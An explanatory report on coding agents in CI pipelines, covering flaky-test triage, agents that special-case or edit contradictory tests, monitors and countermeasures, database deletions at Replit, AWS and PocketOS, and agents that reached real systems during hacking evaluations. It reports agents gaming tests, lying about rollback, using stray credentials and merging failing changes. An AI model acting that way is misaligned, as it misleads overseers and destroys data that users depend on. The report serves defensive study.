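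An agent in a pipeline has evidence beyond the code, such as logs. Gültekin and colleagues searched more than 450,000 pipeline runs and found 86 large tests that had both passed and failed on the same commit. They could identify a cause for 42% of these tests from the code and the log. For the rest, they needed further evidence from the run. An agent that explains failures from stored logs would often lack that evidence too, however good the model. It may still recognise a failure as flaky without knowing the cause, most simply by running the test again.

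Agents may also be adding flaky tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports that static analysis, which checks code without running it, flagged warning signs of flakiness at an average rate of 0.435 in agents' tests and 0.301 in people's. These signs don't confirm that a test is flaky, and people's tests had slightly more of the signs that involve waiting for another process.

### An illustration with 100 failures

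The following numbers are hypothetical. Suppose a pipeline produces 100 failures, of which 80 are flaky and 20 are real. An agent recognises 95% of the flaky ones and wrongly dismisses 20% of the real ones, so it closes 76 flaky failures and 4 real ones. Engineers then have 20 failures to examine instead of 100, and 16 of them are real.

That looks like a good bargain, since 95% of the closed failures were harmless. But the agent has also hidden a fifth of the real defects, and nobody is likely to look at them again until a user does. The result depends heavily on how many failures are flaky to begin with. The next table keeps the agent's error rates the same:

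| Flaky failures out of 100 | Failures the agent closes | Real defects among them |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| 50 | about 58 | 10 (17%) |
| 16 | about 32 | about 17 (53%) |

The last row is not extreme. *AgentAssay* (2026) cites research that puts the flaky share at 2% to 16% of test failures in large projects. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) cites Google's figure that 3.5% of its pipeline runs fail because of flakiness. Because that is a share of all runs, including those that pass, the flaky share of failures could be high or low. If real faults break another 1% of runs, nearly 80% of failures are flaky, and if they break another 20%, about 15% are. A team needs to know its own flaky share of failures before it lets an agent close any of them.

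The action that follows an agent's verdict matters as much as the verdict's accuracy. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026) considers a system in which the verdict "flaky" starts a rerun. If the failure was real, the rerun uses some computing time and the test fails again. In the illustration, a rerun would reveal all four dismissed defects, provided they cause a failure every time.

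### Different verdicts on the same commit

An agent may reach different conclusions when it reads the same failure twice. Berndt and colleagues repeated their experiments with the models' deliberate randomness switched off, and some answers still changed. The overall scores hardly moved, but two runs with the same score can give different answers for individual tests. The researchers conclude that this variation makes such models harder to use in practice. The models they tested are now old and were given only the test code.

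If an agent is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, two runs disagree in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. Repeating the run can help or hurt, depending on how the verdicts are combined. In the illustration above, the agent dismisses a real failure 20% of the time. If it runs three times and a single "flaky" verdict is enough to close the failure, it dismisses 49% of real failures. If all three verdicts must be "flaky", it dismisses 0.8% of real failures and still closes 86% of flaky ones.

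As with two similar agents reviewing a change, the errors probably aren't independent, especially if the log doesn't contain the cause. Verdicts vary less when the evidence is clear. Ghosh had a model check twice whether agents had cheated, and the two checks agreed almost perfectly.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

Researchers have tested several of the obvious remedies on impossible tasks:

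| Measure | Effect on cheating | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tests (Zhong and colleagues) | Falls to nearly zero | Worse results on ordinary tasks |
| Make the tests read-only (Zhong and colleagues) | Falls, most for models that edit tests | Little loss on ordinary tasks |
| Let the agent stop and ask for a person (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, much less change for Opus 4.1 | Slightly worse results on ordinary tasks |
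| Allow one submission instead of several (Zhong and colleagues) | From 38% to 33% on average | Ordinary success falls from 83% to 80% |
| Say that the specification takes priority (Ozer and Nti) | From 88% to 0% across the five models that had cheated | Not measured |
| Say "do not special-case tests" (Ghosh) | Sonnet 5.5 from 22 to 1 of 60 tasks | No measurable loss on ordinary tasks |

Read-only tests now look less useful than they did in 2025. Of the 467 cheating episodes in Ozer and Nti's experiment, only 27 involved an edit to the test file, and none of Ghosh's agents left an edited test behind. Write protection also has to cover more than the tests, since *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists expected outputs, stored snapshots and skip settings among the things agents change. Sometimes a test is wrong and a repair agent needs to edit it, which write protection would prevent.

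Hidden tests handle special-casing better because an agent can't tailor code to inputs it hasn't seen. But the agent must not be able to reach the tests, as METR's example of the secret test suite shows. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures this weakness by planting solutions and held-out tests where an agent could find them and recording whether it opens them. For a company, the larger burden is writing and maintaining a second set of tests.

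The option to stop is particularly useful in unattended runs. An agent that has no way to report a contradiction can only fail or cheat. A report such as "this test contradicts the documentation" helps the people who review the run the next morning. The drawback is that they also spend time on false alarms.

Clear instructions are the simplest remedy and had some of the largest effects. In the sentence about priority, Ozer and Nti also told agents to leave the contradictory test failing and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in the 280 episodes that followed. Warnings of review were less reliable. A notice that a human auditor would review every change cut cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol from 97% to 75% and by Kimi K3 from 95% to 43%, but made little or no difference to the other three models that cheated. When Ghosh told Sonnet 5.5 that an AI reviewer would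 read the transcript, its cheats fell from 22 to 8 out of 60. In an unattended pipeline, such a warning may also be untrue.

A second model can check an agent's work. In Ghosh's study, a model caught all 55 cheats, even when it read only the final report. In Zhong and colleagues' study, older monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, the monitor accepted the agent's description of its special treatment of the test as "backward compatibility".

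Rerunning failed tests is the usual defence against wrong verdicts about flakiness. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports that 99% of flaky jobs passed within five reruns, so a few reruns are a sensible first step. But reruns can take a lot of computing time. Gültekin and colleagues cite a figure of 500 hours of computing a day for reruns in testing one SAP database. They also cite earlier research in which even 10,000 reruns didn't find every flaky test. Nor does a pass on the second attempt prove that the product works. If the application itself fails one time in ten because two processes compete, a rerun will usually hide a fault that customers will meet.

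### How close the experiments come to a company's pipeline

Cheating rates measured on impossible tasks apply only to the impossible tasks an agent encounters. If 2% of a repair agent's tasks were impossible and it cheated on half of those, 1% of its tasks would end in a false pass. None of these experiments measures how common impossible tasks are in real pipelines. They may not be rare for repair agents, because developers who deliberately change a program's behavior often leave behind tests that expect the old behavior.

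Companies also seldom have as clear a specification as the experiments provide. Ozer and Nti's agents could read a few lines stating what the function should do. In many projects the tests are the most exact description available, so an instruction to put the specification first gives the agent little to follow. In such a project, an agent that fits its code to a wrong test may be doing what a new employee would do. The experiments also did not compare agents with engineers on the same tasks, and engineers too add special cases to code and dismiss failures as flaky.

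In other respects, the experiments may understate how often agents cheat. Most use small tasks, and GPT-5 cheated far more on SWE-bench than on puzzles. Ozer and Nti found that, among the three registered models that cheated, the rate rose from 68% to 86% when the agent was told it had already failed repeatedly. That result is exploratory, but a repair agent on its fifth attempt is in a similar position. However, a company has further tests, staging systems and sometimes a reviewer to catch a false pass before it affects users, although the pull-request records suggest that reviewers skip agents' test changes more than any other kind.

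Lee's study comes closest to everyday conditions, with months of unattended runs on a large interface and no contradictions planted by a researcher. But it covers only one prototype, and Lee had to remove the details that would identify the organisation. The weakened check and the deleted test are good evidence that such changes happen without planted contradictions, but two documented cases can't show how often they do.

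## What incident reports show about agents acting on live systems

The experiments on test verdicts used copies of software that nobody depended on, so a wrong verdict led only to a bad score. Incident reports cover agents that reached real data. Most reports come from the person who lost the data, the company that sold the tool, or a journalist relaying either's account, and they often differ on which boundary failed.

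### Replit, AWS and PocketOS

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application by chatting with an agent on Replit, a platform that writes and hosts software. On July 17 he complained that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and lying about a unit test. TechTarget reports that he then posted screenshots in which the agent admitted deleting the live application's database during a code freeze. The freeze was only an instruction, and although the agent was working on the development version, it could also write to live data.

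The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but it did, according to a later post of his that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode. This case is better documented than most because both sides publicly acknowledged the deletion. A false statement like this about recovery could do more harm after an unattended run, since someone who read it the next morning might start rebuilding and overwrite data that a rollback would have saved.

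The second case involves Kiro, an Amazon coding agent. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let it resolve a problem "without intervention", in the words of an anonymous source who spoke to the Financial Times (FT) and was quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. According to The Decoder's summary of the FT's report, the agent deleted and recreated a customer-facing system, which caused a 13-hour interruption.

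Employees told the FT that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The FT's article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, adds that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which is normally required. Kiro, one of Amazon's AI tools, asks for authorisation by default, but Amazon said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

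Amazon disputes much of the story. It says the event affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer asked about the interruption. It attributes the event to a misconfigured role that could have caused the same trouble with any tool, and it denies the FT's claim that a second event affected AWS. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access. Amazon has kept its internal report private, so outsiders can't check who noticed the fault or how engineers restored the service. In both accounts, access controls were too loose. Of the three cases, this is the closest to an unattended run.

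PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms, lost its production database on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Cursor, an AI agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment when a credential didn't match. It took a token from an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

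Jer Crane, the founder, had created that token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete data. Crane writes that Railway offers no way to restrict a token. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens for a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane's token covered the whole account. Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the API the agent called carried them out immediately.

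The two accounts differ most on backups. Crane found them gone along with the volume and restored a copy that was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars, and Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes that the backups only looked unavailable and that Railway also keeps off-site copies for disasters. Crane had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, yet more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't say whether recovery was possible. In an April 27 post quoted by Tom's Hardware, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Both accounts may be accurate, but backups that a customer can't see are little help during an outage.

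The command and the token's scope are firmer evidence than the agent's "confession", which news coverage emphasized. In it, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is plausible, but the model generated it afterwards, when Crane asked why it had acted, and such text isn't a record of what produced the command.

### Tests that empty the database they connect to

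Many test suites routinely delete data. *Database Testing*, part of the documentation for the web framework Laravel, describes a built-in component that resets the database after each test so that leftover data doesn't interfere with the next one. This is good practice on a test database, but if the settings point to the live database, the component deletes real records, and the tests may well pass even so.

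Bruno Lemos, a developer at Unlayer, lost a production database in July 2026, apparently because OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran destructive tests. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, describes a screenshot in which the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests". Integration tests check that the parts of a system work together, usually including the database. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the event to July 13 and notes that OpenAI later acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards. Before the launch, OpenAI had warned that the model tended to go beyond the user's intent more than GPT-5.5 did. This is the closest case here to the work of a test agent, but the explanation again comes from the model.

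OpenAI has explained some related deletions, which involved files rather than Lemos's database. Willison quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, who found that GPT-5.6 had mistakenly deleted users' home directories while trying to set up a temporary directory. This happened most often when users had given the agent full access without a sandbox.

On July 28, an agent running Claude Opus 5 made a similar mistake with a database. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676*, a developer had given the agent access to production, and it was repairing the database structure of a personal project. It ran a command that compares two versions of a structure using a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the tool can empty. The agent gave the live database's address as the shadow's, and the tool deleted all 22 tables. The developer, who later recovered or rebuilt most of the content, posted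 on Reddit that this happened ten minutes after first trying the product. The account comes from one anonymous user, but the sequence of events is technically plausible.

Other reports of this kind give less detail. Prisma, which makes the tool in the Reddit case, cites an agent whose response to a warning about the database structure led to the loss of 87 tables. yurukusa, on a page promoting a script that blocks such commands, includes one line about an agent that loaded a settings file with a production address and ran tests that wiped the database.

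People also make this mistake without an agent. In *Running `php artisan test` deletes my database* (bryanhoffman), a programmer following a Laravel course describes running the standard test command and losing almost everything in the main database. That programmer had decided to run the tests, whereas a repair agent may start them as a minor step in another task.

### A night of automatic test runs

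A case from June 2026 comes closest to involving agents whose runs are triggered by events. In *The Test Suite Was the Incident*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes trying to merge about a dozen pull requests before bed. The project, Zabriskie, was a social app for live music fans, and AI agents had written nearly all of its code and tests. OpenAI's Codex did most of the night's work. Each change went through the test pipeline, which ran 168 times that night and failed 49 times.

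One pull request was meant to make the tests faster. At 2:32 a.m. its check was failing, and Meiklejohn had already identified it as broken. To clear the queue, the project had temporarily relaxed branch protection, the setting that can block a merge when checks fail. The agent merged the pull request anyway at 2:51. Another pull request reversed the change one minute later, but the workflow runs the change had started had to be cancelled by hand.

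Meiklejohn reports no harm to users. Runner time that night cost about $180, and Meiklejohn attributes most of that to badly designed test data. Many tests shared the same fictional user, so when one test signed that user up for a concert, another that expected a single attendee began to fail. Agents then investigated the symptoms one pull request at a time. The one-minute recovery depended on somebody being awake. If the agent had merged the change during an overnight run, other branches could have picked it up before morning.

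### Evaluations that reached real systems

In several incidents in 2026, agents acted on systems that belonged to other people during hacking exercises that evaluators had set to measure the agents' abilities. Those exercises are very different from running a team's test suite.

Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reports that in July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a security test and hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. In response, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases and found some in which the agent had not needed to escape because its internet connection was already open.

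The results appear in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a comparable disclosure, *Incident Report*.

| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs reviewed | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs affected | 6, in three incidents | 10, with 19 unsanctioned actions |
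| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Safeguards | Without the usual misuse filters and monitoring | Developers' cyber filters switched off |
| Outcome | Three organisations breached | Attempts against real people and organisations, no harm found |
| Detection | Review of old transcripts, about three months after the earliest incidents | Security alert, within about three days |

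Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was false because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment. In the most serious incident, the model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic managed to contact two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

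The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that the system was live and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that possibility but concluded again that it was in a simulation. A newer internal model stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Reports in this field rarely publish the total number of runs, but this rate doesn't apply to test agents in pipelines, because Anthropic had told the models to break into something and the total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, however far it was from a real target.

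AISI's share is far higher, at 8% of runs. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. The affected runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort. The worst was an attempt to get malicious code into an open-source project, which a human maintainer refused.

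AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time, but it ended every run within an hour of the alert. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules, much like the impossible tasks in the experiments on cheating. This mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed.

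The most useful lesson for an ordinary pipeline is that a statement in a prompt doesn't cut off a machine's network access. Before the agent starts, a short script can check which outside addresses the runner can reach. Anthropic lists such a check among the measures that could have prevented its incidents.

### What separation costs in realism

Most of the damage to databases required a credential that worked on production. If staging and production have separate accounts, a staging key can't delete live data. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point also recommends giving each agent its own account with only the rights it needs. Either measure helps only if the agent can't read a file that contains a production key, as it could at PocketOS.

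The drawback is that tests no longer exercise the live system's permissions. A release can pass in staging and then fail in production because a role there is configured differently. Someone also has to keep the two sets of permissions in sync. A token with too few permissions blocks useful work, as happened when the dotnet/runtime scanner could no longer file issues.

Separate accounts may not protect production if a wrong name or address leads the agent to the production key. In *I let Claude Code run --dangerously-skip-permissions on my production DB*, 강해수 describes loading the production settings file instead of the development one in a session where the agent could act without asking permission. The agent altered the live database, but it only added a column, so no data was lost.

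With a disposable environment, the pipeline creates a new database for each run and throws it away afterwards. If the runner has no credential for any other database, mixing up database names causes an error instead of a deletion. Zabriskie's pipeline worked roughly this way. Each of eight parallel jobs built its own database by replaying more than 900 past changes. On average, a run used about 70 minutes of combined machine time and cost about a dollar. An abandoned speed-up would have built the database once and copied it, but preparing the copy took 11 minutes, while an entire earlier run took 13.

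A new database also lacks the history of a live one. One of Zabriskie's data corrections failed in testing because it expected a particular user who didn't exist in the fresh copy. More worryingly, a change can work on a small, clean database and fail on millions of old records, some of which break rules the team introduced later.

Teams that need realistic data can let the agent work on a copy of production. PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) tests a design in which one agent investigates a problem and rehearses the change on clones, a second agent reviews the results, and a fixed program makes the change. Only that program can write to the live database. In the test, models acting alone broke running database clusters 13 times. The design blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 99.7% of the safe ones. PostgresAI sells cloning software and ran the test itself. Because there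 were only 13 harmful changes, the 95% confidence interval for the share blocked is wide, from about 64% to nearly 100%.

A clone of the live database brings customers' personal data into the test environment, where an agent may send some of it to a model provider. The clone also has no real traffic, so testing on it may not reveal that a change would lock a table while thousands of people are using it. Read-only access to the live database is simpler and enough for many diagnoses, but an agent can't use it to test anything that writes data.

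Delays and confirmations make a mistake easier to reverse. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletions made through its API too, which would have let PocketOS undo the command. But 48 hours can be too short for unattended work. If an agent deletes something at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours have passed and the data may be gone. A team that runs agents over the weekend needs a longer delay, or an alert that reaches someone. Delayed deletion also makes it harder to test that data disappears when it should.

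Prisma advises that a person confirm any command that empties a database, except on a throwaway database created for the task. Under this rule, a job that runs overnight has to wait until morning for approval. Since August 2025, Prisma's command-line tool has also detected calls from popular AI agents and enforced a version of this rule. But blocking commands by name can miss destructive ones. The agent in the Reddit case dropped 22 tables with a command for comparing database structures. Prisma later addressed this by removing both the reset command and the shadow database from version 8.

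A gate can also block a repair. In April 2026, a release left every page of Zabriskie blank during a concert that its users were discussing. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail*, reports that a check built to slow the agents down had missed the bugs and then prevented the rollback. Meiklejohn had to reverse three releases by hand through the hosting service. Any approval rule for agents needs a tested way for a person to bypass it in an emergency.

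Backups protect against a deletion only if the credential used to delete the data can't also delete the backups. Tom's Hardware reports another case, in which Claude Code deleted a developer's database and its snapshots, erasing two and a half years of records. AWS support helped restore the data within about a day. The developer, Grigorev, admitted relying too much on the agent. He has since added deletion protection, and he now regularly tests whether backups can be restored and runs destructive commands himself.

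Keeping a backup in a separate account doesn't make the tests less realistic, because they never touch it. The backup requires storage and time for trial restorations, and it can't restore changes made after it was taken. With one backup a day, a deletion at a random moment loses 12 hours of data on average.

Restoring a backup cannot recall an email or cancel a payment. None of the incidents above began with a test that sent real messages or charged real cards, but after PocketOS restored its database, its payment provider kept billing newer customers whose accounts were no longer in it. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks. To prevent real charges and messages, teams usually give tests a payment account in test mode and a mail server that delivers nothing. These substitutes accept almost everything, so a team may not see a bank or spam filter refuse anything until it happens to a real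 customer. A script that pays a small fixed amount to the company's own account can test some of what the substitutes miss without leaving any decisions to the agent.

### How far the incidents apply to unattended runs

None of the agents in these reports of deleted data was started by a schedule or a repository event. The Cline compromise did involve an agent that reacted to new issues, but an attacker caused the harm. The lack of other cases is weak evidence that agents started this way are safe, because companies have little reason to publish failures in their private pipelines, and a short incident report may not mention what started the agent.

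A person was present in these cases, so applying them to unattended runs is an inference, and it is stronger for the deletions than for the recovery. Having someone present did little to prevent the deletions, since nobody can read and stop a command that takes effect within seconds, but it helped much more afterwards. Crane was in touch with Railway within ten minutes, and Zabriskie's main code was broken for only one minute. After a nightly run, it could take hours for anyone to discover the damage, and in that time other jobs might write new data over it or replace the last good backup.

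An agent can be safer in a pipeline than on a developer's computer. According to Railway, the PocketOS token was stored on the user's machine, where old keys tend to accumulate. A new runner normally holds the repository and the credentials the team chose to provide. A carefully configured unattended run may therefore have access to less than an attended session on a laptop, provided nobody has committed a key to the repository.

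The reports also can't show how often agents damage live systems, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing happened. A handful of public deletions is compatible with a rate of one in a thousand runs or one in a million. Anthropic has used Claude in its own incident response for more than a year, according to the company's *Zero risk isn't the job*. That is a vendor's account of its own product, but thousands of uneventful runs elsewhere would leave even less of a public record.

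According to The Decoder, Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon is one of the few organisations that could test this properly, since it reviews its operational failures internally and presumably knows which changes involved an agent. If it published the number of failures per thousand changes, for agents and for engineers working alone, those figures would be more informative than further accounts of single incidents such as a deleted database.

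Public disclosures overrepresent some kinds of incident and underrepresent others. The AI Incident Database depends mainly on cases already reported elsewhere, which favours dramatic losses and people with an audience. Several companies that retell these incidents sell protection against them. Amazon responded publicly only after the FT obtained details of its internal report. Near misses such as 강해수's mostly go unrecorded, and some victims don't know that anything happened, as Anthropic found when it contacted them. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic "do not establish an industry pattern", although they do show that the risk is real.

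## Who answers for a run that nobody started

When an agent deletes data overnight, someone has to work out the next morning whose run it was. GitHub and coding-agent vendors attach a user or an account to most runs, but they use this information mainly to set permissions and billing. The name on the run can belong to someone who had almost nothing to do with the deletion.

### The name on a scheduled run

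GitHub calls the user associated with a run its actor. Nobody starts a scheduled run, so GitHub ties it to someone who earlier made a certain kind of change to the repository. For example, according to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, a user becomes the actor by editing the timing of a dormant schedule to reactivate it, or by changing the default branch, the main line of code on which scheduled workflows run. An administrator who changes a project's default branch from "master" to "main" can therefore become the actor of its nightly test runs without ever having opened the workflow file.

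According to GitHub's *Notifications for workflow runs*, notifications for a scheduled workflow go to the person who created it, until someone else edits its timing or re-enables it. The run may therefore be listed under the administrator's name while the failure notices go to a developer.

Neither person has to work for the company any more. Removing a user from an organisation doesn't stop the schedules that have that user as their actor, because GitHub checks whether the account itself is active. If the company manages its employees' accounts centrally and deactivates one, that account's schedules do stop. A departure can therefore leave a nightly agent running in a former employee's name, or stop a nightly test suite that others still rely on.

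The rule seems to have been stricter before. In *Scheduled actions in an enterprise*, a 2024 question on GitHub's forum, a company described plans to run nightly workflows for one to two thousand repositories. It cited documentation saying that a schedule stopped when the person who last set it left the organisation, and wrote that re-enabling so many workflows by hand was not viable. The current rule solves that problem, but it also removes an interruption that would have forced somebody to take over the workflow.

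### Events, requests and reruns

CI/CD systems normally attribute an event-triggered run to the person who caused the event. If a developer opens a pull request and an agent starts testing it, the developer is the actor, even if a colleague wrote the agent's instructions. Systems attribute an on-demand run to whoever pressed the button or, if a program requested the run, to the owner of the token the program used.

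A shared token can make it unclear who started a run. Anthropic lets users save a task for Claude Code that starts on a schedule, on a GitHub event or on a web request. Anyone who has the token created for that task can start it by web request, but the resulting commits, pull requests and Slack messages appear under the account of the person who created the task. Anthropic limits the damage from a leaked token by labelling any text sent with the request as untrusted data.

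GitHub's *Differentiating triggering actor from executing actor* (2022) announced a change under which a rerun keeps the original actor's permissions, while GitHub displays the person who requested it. This makes reruns behave consistently, but a tester who reruns a failed nightly job may start a run with access to secrets that the tester could not use directly.

### Runs under a bot's name

A team can run an agent under a service account, which belongs to a program, instead of tying it to an employee. Cursor's *Automations* describes both options for its scheduled and event-triggered agents. The table compares them with Anthropic's scheduled tasks and GitHub's Copilot automations.

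| Arrangement | Pull requests appear under | Usage counts against | Who else can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot automation | Its creator | Its creator | Repository administrators, by disabling automations there |
| Claude Code scheduled task | Its creator | Its creator | Organisation owners, by turning off these tasks for all members |
| Cursor automation, run as its creator | Its creator | Its creator | Team administrators |
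| Cursor automation, run as a service account | The account `cursor` | The team | Team administrators |

A service account keeps working when an employee leaves and doesn't use anyone's personal permissions, but someone still has to record which people are responsible for it. Cursor now creates a separate service account for each automation that uses one, although the number in the account's name isn't the automation's ID. Some older automations share one account called `automations` until someone next saves them, so the account name alone isn't enough to identify which of them acted.

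A single run can also act under several names. When a Cursor automation runs as its creator, the pull request appears under the creator's GitHub account, comments and approvals appear under `cursor`, and Slack messages come from the Cursor bot. On Enterprise plans, the team's audit log records changes to shared automations but not to private ones.

### What agent logs add

To find out what an agent did, an investigator needs its session log, which contains the prompt, the model's responses and the tool calls. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026) explains that each of the agent's commits names Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and links to the session log. A reviewer who finds a strange line of code can follow the link to the instructions behind it. But deleting a database leaves no commit, so an investigator has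 to look for a session that matches the time of the deletion.

GitHub's audit log helps trace an agent's run to a person. *Audit log events for agents* lists a field that marks the actor as an agent, another that identifies the session, and a third for "The person who initiated the agentic event." That definition fits a developer who hands Copilot a task. For a nightly automation, the closest match is its creator, who probably wasn't present when it ran.

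The log view covers the last 180 days. If an agent starts damaging records in January and a customer complains in August, the earliest events will no longer appear in it. *Who was the agent acting on behalf of*, a blog post by the security company Cantina, also points out that the log excludes prompts users send to Copilot on their own machines.

Companies can keep a fuller record. GitHub's *Copilot agent session streaming is now in public preview* (2026) describes a feed of prompts, responses and tool calls that an enterprise can send to its own logging system. An administrator has to switch it on, and GitHub limits the preview to certain enterprise setups, including those with centrally managed accounts. GitHub shortens records larger than 1 MB, or roughly 250,000 tokens of English text, so only very long requests should lose anything.

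A run's status is much weaker evidence than its transcript. In Claude Code's list of past runs, "Succeeded" means the session ended without a reported failure, and Anthropic tells users to read the transcript to see whether the work was done. If someone archives the session of a successful run, the run's status changes to "Cancelled". The account holder can also delete the session. After an incident, a company should copy the transcript before anyone archives or deletes the session.

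### Spending that belongs to no user

Until June 2026, a team that ran gh-aw with Copilot had to supply a personal access token. GitHub attributes the model usage in such a run to the token's owner and limits it by that person's Copilot allowance. GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* announced that a workflow can instead use its built-in token, in which case GitHub bills the organisation that owns the repository. On July 2, GitHub (2026) extended this option to Copilot's command-line tool in any workflow.

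Switching from a personal token to the built-in one improves security, because a copied personal token can work for months, while the built-in token lasts only for the run. An agent that depends on a personal token may also stop working when the token's owner leaves. But GitHub explains that user-level budgets no longer apply with the built-in token "because the cost is not attributed to a user."

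According to GitHub's *Budgets for usage-based billing*, a user-level budget always blocks further use once it is spent. Budgets for cost centres, organisations and enterprises let charges continue past the limit unless an administrator has enabled "Stop usage when budget limit is reached", which is off by default.

Suppose a nightly agent uses $10 per run and the token's owner has a monthly budget of $20. If the agent uses the owner's personal token, it stops after two nights. The owner also loses the Copilot features that use credits until the next billing cycle or until an administrator raises the budget, so somebody notices quickly. With organisation billing, the agent can run for 30 nights and spend $300. gh-aw's default caps of $10 per run and $50 per day wouldn't prevent this. A workflow that calls Copilot's command-line tool directly doesn't have these caps, so its author has to set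 a session limit.

The organisation can still trace the cost to a particular workflow. One gh-aw command lists recent runs with their estimated cost, and another examines a single run. Somebody has to check this information, though, and GitHub's *Managing AI credits* advises companies to decide early who responds to usage alerts. The same checklist recommends a user-level budget for everyone, but these budgets don't cover runs billed to the organisation.

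### Four questions about one deletion

Who caused a run, who authorised it, who could have stopped it and who must repair the damage are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. An invented example shows how much the answers can differ.

A company's agent runs the test suite at 2 a.m. every night. Dana wrote the workflow in January, Marek approved it, and Dana left in May. In June, Ines changed the repository's default branch, which made her the actor GitHub lists for the nightly run. In August, Tomas needed the live database for a migration and added its password to the settings that the test workflow loads. One night in September, the staging database is down. The agent's instructions are to get the suite running, so it tries the live database password, which works. Every test passes, and GitHub addresses the success notice to Dana, but the suite clears the customer table before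 each test, so the run has deleted the live customer records.

The agent's command deleted the records, but only because the agent had the password, the outage led it to try that password, and the test suite cleared tables. An investigator could reconstruct this chain from the session log and the database's log. Ines's name on the run doesn't help explain the deletion, because her change to the default branch had no effect on what the agent did.

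Dana and Marek agreed to nightly tests on staging, and Tomas agreed to a migration. None of them agreed to let an agent use the live database. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its scheduled tasks, where the stored prompt "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run." The agent had the password it needed to delete customer data, but nobody had given it permission to do so.

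Nobody was able to stop the command at 2 a.m. Tomas could have removed the password after the migration, and the database administrator could have refused connections from test runners. Marek could have asked what the agent would do when staging was unavailable. In the morning, the urgent question is who can stop the next run. If the agent runs from a workflow file, a colleague with write access can disable it. If it runs from a private automation, the colleague first has to identify its creator or find an administrator.

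Most of the repair falls to other people, such as the database engineers who restore a backup and the support staff who tell customers what happened. The customers dealt with the company, so they will expect it to put things right, whichever employee made the mistake. Dana can't help, and Ines may know nothing about the tests. Unless the company has already put a team on call for its nightly runs, it will have to choose one during the incident.

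### Where responsibility should rest

One answer is that the workflow's owner is responsible, as with any script. Amazon's account of the Kiro interruption, which attributes it to a misconfigured role, comes close to this view. The owner chose the agent's tools and schedule and can change them, and making one person responsible keeps everyone involved from blaming someone else. However, an agent's owner can't read its commands in advance, as a script's author can. In the example, the owner had also left before Tomas added the password. The position works better if the owner is a current team that has formally accepted the workflow, and if a departing employee's workflows must be reassigned.

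Holding the approver responsible makes sense for code changes, because a reviewer sees the finished change and can refuse it. GitHub's controls depend on a separate reviewer, since the creator of an automation can't approve the pull requests it opens. But the deletion in the example happened during the test run, before there was a pull request to review. Marek had approved only the workflow file, months before the agent chose its commands. With automatic merging, there may be no approver.

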